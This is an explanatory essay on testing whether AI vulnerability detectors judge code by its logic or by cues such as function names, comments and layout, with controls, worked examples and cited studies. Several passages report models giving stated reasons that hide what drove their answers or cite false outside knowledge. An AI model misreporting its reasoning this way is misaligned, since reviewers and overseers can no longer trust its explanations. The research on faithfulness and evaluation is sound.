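In their main example, a function calls `cache_remove`, and an outdated comment beside the call describes it as removing an entry. The call removes only the entry's key from an index. Later, the function frees the entry's memory and then uses it, a real flaw called use-after-free. A model reported a use-after-free but placed it too early, because it relied on the comment and treated the memory as already freed. A second model, asked to judge this explanation, also relied on the comment. Deleting the comment might not have changed the verdict, since the real flaw would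 still be there, so a test that recorded only verdicts could have missed the mistake.

VERA has the model fill in a structured record instead of writing a free-form explanation. The record lists the relevant variables and memory operations, traces how each piece of memory changes state (from allocated to freed, for example), and gives the resulting flaws and the verdict. Eight checks then look for eight kinds of error. Ordinary software does most of the checking, such as comparing the list with the code and making sure the verdict doesn't contradict the record. Language models handle questions of meaning, such as whether a claim is based on a function's name or a comment rather than the code.

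To test the audit, the researchers planted 13 kinds of error in the records, such as a variable that doesn't exist, a missing step or a reversed verdict. Three of the checks, including the one for contradictory verdicts, caught every planted error of their kind. The check for missing or invented variables and operations caught 53–68%, depending on the type of flaw. The check for unsupported assumptions, which covers claims based on names and comments, caught 20–47% when run with GPT-4.1 and 90–100% with Mistral Large.

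Planted errors show whether the audit notices a known mistake, but not whether the errors it reports in ordinary records are real or important.

Hu and colleagues then ran the audit on records from six models, covering 851 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions. Errors were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. Wrong state changes appeared in 39% of the records in each group, and the record conflicted with the verdict in 64% of those with correct verdicts and 59% of those with incorrect ones.

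This differs sharply from Lu and colleagues' results, where the totals imply that about 98% of wrong verdicts and 30% of correct ones came with faulty reasoning. The two studies measured different things. A model that misses a flaw can hardly name its cause, but it can make a mistake in a detailed record whether or not its verdict is right. If the recorded errors had usually affected the verdict, they should have been rarer when the verdict was correct. Probably either many of them were too minor to matter or the record didn't reflect how the model decided.

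Two of Hu and colleagues' headline figures need qualifying. They report that a language model judging free-form explanations missed 87% of the reasoning errors that VERA found. But VERA checked the structured records, so the 87% could include mistakes made in filling in the records that weren't in the free-form explanations. They also state that about 60% of correct verdicts in a manual review came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but that figure isn't in their detailed results. In that review of four models, 19–34% of explanations relied on claims that the reviewers couldn't verify from the code. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its explanations, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

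The paired functions give better evidence that the models' reasoning wasn't about the flaw. For about a third of 777 pairs, VERA found exactly the same errors in the reasoning about the vulnerable and repaired versions. All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, and VERA found errors in the reasoning for 98% of them. The models seem to have reacted to code that looked dangerous and then filled in a record to match.

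Other researchers have found much better explanations. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), human graders gave Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations full marks 93.6% of the time and zero for correctness 1.2% of the time. In a preliminary study of 30 pairs of functions, Liu and Gao found that deepseek-chat's individual statements about the code were almost always correct, although it judged only about a third of the pairs correctly. It erred by leaving things out or drawing the wrong conclusion, so an explanation can pass a sentence-by-sentence check and still support a false verdict.

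### Did the stated reason produce the verdict?

Even when a reason is true, this grading doesn't show whether the model used it to reach its verdict. To find out, researchers add a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the cue appears in the model's stated reason.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword count found such acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the finished vulnerability report may therefore miss a cue that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

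Short justifications can be even less informative. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models choose the better of two texts, one labeled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025. On one set of questions, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but its justifications never mentioned the dates.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) offers the explanation that a model generates its account in the same way as its answer, with no special access to how it reached that answer. Asking for a reason can also change the answer, so a tester should ask for one both before and after an edit, or not at all. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research showing that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the problem. A model may need to write out its steps to track memory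 through a long function, but probably not to judge `copy_bad`.

Stated reasons still carry some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes. They tested explanations from 18 models. Five models, some of them among the 18, predicted each model's answers to slightly altered questions about health, business and ethics, with and without the explanation for its original answer. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible. For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, or 30%.

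The explanations removed 11–37% of the error, depending on the model. They also reduced error more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some access to its own criteria. But in 5–15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car in a moral dilemma, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

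### Both checks on copy_bad

Suppose a model calls `copy_bad` vulnerable because nothing limits `n`. The reason is correct, but the comment "FLAW" is on the same line as the `memcpy` call, so the model could have taken both the verdict and the location from the comment. To check, the tester deletes the comment, renames the function `copy_good` and asks again.

| Cause stated at first | Verdict stays "vulnerable" | Verdict changes to "safe" |
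|---|---|---|
| Nothing limits n | The model named the flaw and didn't need the telltale words | The cause is true, but the words probably influenced the verdict |
| The function uses `buf` after returning (false) | The model didn't need the words, but it hasn't identified the flaw | The words probably influenced the verdict, and the model gave a false cause to go with it |

Both the stated cause and the verdict need checking, because a model could name the missing limit but change its verdict when the function is renamed, or keep answering "vulnerable" for a false reason. GPT-5.2 had similar faults in Shahriar and colleagues' study, where it changed some verdicts when the author's job title changed and then often reported flaws that didn't exist.

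The tester can also check the stated cause by removing it. If the model attributes the vulnerability to the missing limit, the tester can restore the original name and comment and add `if (n > 16) return;` before the copy. The model should now answer "safe", because the problem it described is gone. If it still answers "vulnerable" and can't identify another flaw, its verdict didn't depend on the missing limit.

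## What a changed or unchanged answer proves

Suppose a model calls `copy_bad` vulnerable but answers "safe" after a tester renames the function `copy_good`. The model may have relied on the word "bad", it may react to any edit that makes the code look unfamiliar, or its answers may vary between runs on the same code. Testing each of these explanations requires a different control.

| Explanation of the flip | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
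|---|---|---|
| The model followed the cue | Point the cue at a different answer, in both directions | Answers move wherever the cue points |
| The edit made the code unfamiliar | Make an irrelevant edit of the same kind and size | The irrelevant edit flips about as many answers |
| Answers vary from run to run | Run the unedited program several times | Answers to the unedited program change about as often |

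More than one explanation can hold in the same test. Suppose the renaming flips 20% of a model's verdicts, an irrelevant edit flips 12%, and a second run on the unedited programs flips 5%. Roughly 5 of the 20 points come from random variation, another 7 from sensitivity to edits in general, and the remaining 8 from the names. This breakdown is approximate because some verdicts would have flipped for more than one reason.

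### Flips across a test set

Setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero reduces random variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), identical runs at temperature zero still had a flip rate of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that repeated runs aren't a sufficient control. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Rewording one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show gender bias.

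In another experiment, they made four kinds of edit to 100 patient descriptions and asked two Llama models three yes-or-no questions about each. This gave 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit had more effect than running the same prompt again, but in 12 of those 14 it had no clear effect beyond that of rewording the text. The comparison can still detect a strong effect. When the researchers swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after rewording.

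An edit that fails this comparison may still have a real effect. The samples were small, and Yang and colleagues point out that rewording can slightly change the meaning of a medical case, which makes the control too strict.

The irrelevant edit should also be about as large as the relevant one. For one of the three questions, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the researchers increased the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%. A heavy rewrite would therefore be an unfair control for renaming one function.

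The kind of edit used as a control also matters. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested which edits affected image classifiers more than simple pixel changes did. The test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 irrelevant edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. It flagged none when Alavi used irrelevant edits of this kind as the control instead, though Alavi made this change only after seeing the first results. For `copy_bad`, a good control would be to rename it `move_bad`, which changes the name but keeps the telling word, `bad`.

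When only two verdicts are possible, the direction of a flip is more informative if the tester changes the names both ways, calling the flawed function `copy_good` and the repaired one `copy_bad`. A model that relies on the names should then miss the flaw in the first and wrongly flag the second. If the edits merely pushed the model toward "vulnerable", it would give that answer more often for both.

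Yang and colleagues used this kind of two-way test on biographies of professors and nurses. They asked Qwen3-32B to choose each person's profession and swapped the gendered words in both directions. On average, swapping male words for female ones lowered the model's log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about half a unit. The effect was statistically clear, but the swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, because the log-odds usually favoured one profession by too much for a half-unit shift to matter.

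### A flip on one program

A result for a whole test set doesn't show what happened on any one program. If a model follows false names on 23% of programs, `copy_bad` may or may not be one of them.

Repeated runs help here, but counting flips can mislead. Suppose the model calls the original program vulnerable with probability p and the edited version vulnerable with probability q. Two runs on the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A run on the original and a run on the edited version disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, both probabilities of disagreement are 0.5. The edit has made the model much more likely to answer "vulnerable" without producing any extra flips.

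*Instability Floors* (2026), a study of medical AI agents, explains that the baseline has to average the disagreement between runs on the same version across both versions. In this example, two runs on the edited program disagree with probability 0.18, so the average is 0.34. The observed 0.5 exceeds it by 0.16, which is the square of the change from p to q.

A simpler check for a single program is to give the model each version several times and compare how often it gives each answer. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested models that write code, using ten runs of each prompt when the temperature was above zero. Suppose a model calls `copy_bad` vulnerable in nine of ten runs and the renamed version vulnerable in two of ten. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 0.5% of the time. For counts of nine and six, the figure would be about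 30%.

A reliable difference shows that the renaming changed the model's behaviour on this program, but other names might have changed it just as much. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each targeted swap with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. A tester could likewise give `copy_bad` 20 meaningless names. If the model still answers "vulnerable" for nearly all of them but "safe" for `copy_good`, it is probably responding to the word "good". In that case, the word "bad" wasn't necessary for the original verdict, even though replacing it with "good" changed the verdict.

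### When the answer stays the same

If the answer stays the same when a cue is removed, the model could reach that answer without the cue, but it may still have used the cue when it was there. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the two rocks hit and shatter it together. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so someone who removed one rock at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

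`copy_bad` contains two cues that could give away the answer, the word "bad" in its name and the comment "FLAW". If either is enough to make a model answer "vulnerable", removing only one won't change the answer. The tester therefore needs four versions of the program, one with both cues, one with only the word "bad", one with only the comment, and one with neither.

| Version of `copy_bad` | Solver that uses either word | Solver that looks for the bounds check |
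|---|---|---|
| Both words kept | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Neutral name, comment kept | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Name kept, comment deleted | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Neutral name, comment deleted | Can no longer answer reliably | Vulnerable |

Only the last version distinguishes the two solvers. The model might still be reacting only to `memcpy`, so the tester should also add the bounds check and see whether the verdict changes to "safe".

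When a model can use either of two cues, removing both lowers its performance across a whole test set by much more than the two separate drops combined. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues therefore also test removing the cues together.

The opposite can happen if the model needs both words to agree. It might then lose 35 correct answers when the names are removed, the same 35 when the comments are removed, and still only those 35 when both are removed. Adding the separate losses would count every affected program twice.

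The number of versions doubles with each new cue, so eight cues would require 256 versions. Mueller, writing about components inside neural networks, recommends adding suspected causes as well as removing them. A tester can start with the repaired function, with a neutral name and no comment, and add one suggestive word at a time. If adding only the comment "FLAW" changes the model's answer from "safe" to "vulnerable", that comment is enough to mislead the model on this function. This method requires only one version per cue, but it misses cues that affect the answer only in combination.

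Measuring the model's confidence can also reveal cues that don't change its answer. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures containing eight artificial cues, such as a coloured patch or a border. Changing one cue rarely flipped a prediction, because the other seven still supported the original answer. A test that counted flips found no cues in three of five training runs. A test that measured changes in the gap between the scores for "cat" and "dog" found all eight.

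A code model's probabilities can also shift considerably while its answer stays the same. In *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023) deleted pieces of programs step by step, keeping only deletions that left the model's answer unchanged. For two small vulnerability detectors, at least one deletion changed the probability of the answer by 0.1 or more in 46% and 55% of the programs. The deleted pieces included working code, so these figures don't measure reliance on cues. If a commercial model doesn't reveal its probabilities, the share of repeated runs that end in "vulnerable" is a rough substitute.

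A model may also have a backup method. In a variant of the bottle example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A model might likewise take its answer from the comment when there is one and analyse the code only when there isn't. Deleting the comment would then leave the verdict unchanged, even though the comment had produced it. A false comment could expose the model's reliance on comments by leading it to a wrong verdict. This may be why, in Shen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini chose the right description almost every time with neutral names but often chose the wrong one with names from another program.

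### Layout as a cue

Renaming identifiers and deleting comments leave other cues in a program, such as its layout (spaces, indentation and line breaks). In *Broken Promises* (2023), Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues tested five vulnerability detectors on C and C++ functions before and after the functions were reformatted in four standard styles.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed functions a detector catches and the share of sound functions it clears. Guessing would score 50%. The last column is for a version of the functions with random variable names, no comments and a standard layout.

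| Detector | Original | Reformatted only | Reformatted, renamed, no comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 94.6 | 59.0–59.2 | 50.7 |
| LineVul | 93.1 | 57.7–59.0 | 50.4 |
| ReVeal | 63.6 | 63.4–63.6 | 62.3 |
| StackLSTM | 62.8 | 62.8 | 61.0 |
| CGIN | 61.6 | 60.4–63.4 | 58.0 |

The two language models, CodeT5+ and LineVul, had looked far better than the other models but did slightly worse than them once the layout changed. Someone who saw only the first and last columns might have attributed CodeT5+'s 44-point loss to the names and comments, although reformatting alone lowered its score by 35. A renaming tool that parses a program and prints it out again can change the layout in the same way, so the tester should also run the tool with renaming switched off and use the result as the control.

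Layout can predict flaws because each project has its own style, and one project may contribute an unusually large share of the flawed functions. Other accidental patterns can also predict flaws. LineVul correctly flagged a function from the programming language PHP, but it pointed to a harmless line that created a table of numbers. The most influential parts of that line included the word `float` and double braces, which appeared together in 198 flawed functions and only 67 sound ones in the training data. After the researchers slightly disguised the code, LineVul called the function clean, though the flaw was still there.

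Imgrund and colleagues didn't give flawless functions the layout typical of flawed ones, so their results don't show that the detectors treated a particular style as a sign of a flaw. Reformatting could also have lowered the scores because the new layout differed from the training data. Either way, the high scores didn't carry over to other software. On functions from Chromium and Debian, LineVul scored 50%, while a version trained on uniformly formatted code scored 64%. These were small models trained on one collection, and larger general-purpose models may be less sensitive to layout.

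### When a name is good evidence

Unlike double braces, a name can reasonably count as evidence of a flaw. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that programmers choose names deliberately and that removing them takes away useful information. Shen and colleagues argue that neither people nor models should ignore names. They cite research showing that descriptive names help programmers find some defects faster, and that misleading landmarks in code can give programmers a wrong first impression.

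A control edit can't resolve this objection, because it can show that a model is unusually sensitive to names but not whether the model should be sensitive to them.

Multiple-choice tests raise a similar problem when a model gets the right answer without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. It could also infer that the question is probably about recycling and choose the can for that reason, which is much closer to what the test is meant to measure.

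For code, it depends on what else the model can see. Suppose a function calls `check_length(n)` before copying n bytes, and the model can't see inside `check_length`. The name is then the best evidence that a check exists, and a careful programmer would rely on it too, at least provisionally. If the model can see that `check_length` only prints n, the name no longer counts as evidence. In terms of probability:

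P(vulnerable | code and name) = P(vulnerable | code)

This holds whenever the visible code is enough to determine the answer. Even if 90% of functions called `copy_checked` are safe, one that copies n bytes into a 16-byte buffer without limiting n is still unsafe.

A model therefore makes an error when it follows a name that the visible code contradicts. False names test for this error better than neutral ones, provided that the visible code determines the answer. The visible code did determine the answer in Shen and colleagues' test with variable types, and a false name did little harm there.

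A name can also be useful only in the test, like `_bad` in the Juliet programs. Even a usually reliable name is poor evidence if the code's author wants to hide something.

### Separating helpful from misleading effects

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tried to keep the benefit of names while reducing the harm. Their method, CREAM, has a model score three versions of each program. Score C comes from the code without its names, score N from the names alone, and score B from both together. During most of training, the model learns to predict the right answer from the average of the three scores, and also from C and N separately.

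The researchers treated the direct path from names to answer as misleading, and the path that combines names with code as helpful. When the trained model makes a prediction, CREAM therefore gives the names-only score less weight:

final score = C + B + (1 − α)N

The names-only score counts in full when α is 0 and is removed entirely when α is 1, though the names still contribute through B. The researchers used values of α between 0.4 and 0.8.

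In this invented example, positive scores mean "vulnerable" and negative ones mean "safe". The code alone adds +1, the names alone add −2, and their combination adds −0.5. These sum to −1.5, so the model answers "safe". With α at 0.8, the names-only score shrinks to −0.4, the total becomes +0.1, and the answer changes to "vulnerable".

Gao and colleagues tested the method on C functions from the projects QEMU and FFmpeg, replacing the names with others drawn at random from the same data. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

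| Model | Original names | Original, with CREAM | Replaced names | Replaced, with CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 58.6 | 60.0 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| BiLSTM | 62.1 | 62.3 | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| Devign | 55.8 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| CodeBERT | 63.5 | 64.1 | 57.2 | 62.0 |

CREAM recovered most of the accuracy CodeBERT had lost, without reducing accuracy on the original programs. This was the only statistically significant improvement in the table. The researchers reported the best of three runs for every model.

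Most of the improvement came from the training, not from subtracting the names-only score. With α set to 0, CodeBERT still got 61.3% right on the renamed programs, so the subtraction added only 0.7 points. Learning to answer from code without names may have been more important.

The subtraction mattered more for predicting a function's name from its body. On PHP programs with replaced names, CodeBERT's F1 score rose from 23.4 to 31.3 without the subtraction and to 35.8 with it. Averaged over six programming languages, its score rose by 45.6%. The paper's introduction gives 37.9%, but the detailed results list that figure for another model, NCS.

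CREAM gives less weight to whatever a model can predict from names alone, whether or not those names are misleading. But names can be good evidence, since a function with variables called `pivot`, `left` and `right` probably does sort something. Names can also mislead in combination with code, and the formula doesn't correct for that. CREAM can make a model less dependent on names, but it can't show whether a particular answer used them properly.

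### Where models differ from Hans

Hans relied on the questioner's cues for nearly all his correct answers. He was right in only 6% of trials when the large blinders hid the questioner, and in 8% of trials with number cards when the questioner didn't know the answer. Models usually keep much of their accuracy without the cue. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, for example, lost only six points in bug repair when Chen and colleagues replaced the names. Such a model may use a cue on some programs and the code on others, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model is a Clever Hans.

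Hans was also rarely right by luck without his signal, so his failures clearly showed how much he had depended on it. But a model choosing between "vulnerable" and "safe" can lose its only cue and still be right about half the time.

A model can still guess correctly after a cue is removed, so the fall in accuracy can understate how many of its answers depended on the cue. Suppose a model gets all 100 verdicts right on a balanced set of flawed and sound programs, and 20 of those verdicts depend entirely on a cue. If it guesses on those 20 once the cue is gone, it will get about ten right, and its accuracy will fall by only about ten points. If it instead answers "safe" whenever it is unsure, it will get the flawed programs among the 20 wrong and the sound ones right, so a test with only sound programs would show no loss.

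Luck is an even bigger problem when testing a single program. A model that guesses after losing the cue has a 50% chance of repeating its original verdict, and at temperature zero it may repeat the same guess on nearly every run. Asking the model to identify the faulty line as well makes a lucky answer less likely. In a 40-line function, a random choice would be right only 2.5% of the time, which is closer to the odds Hans faced.
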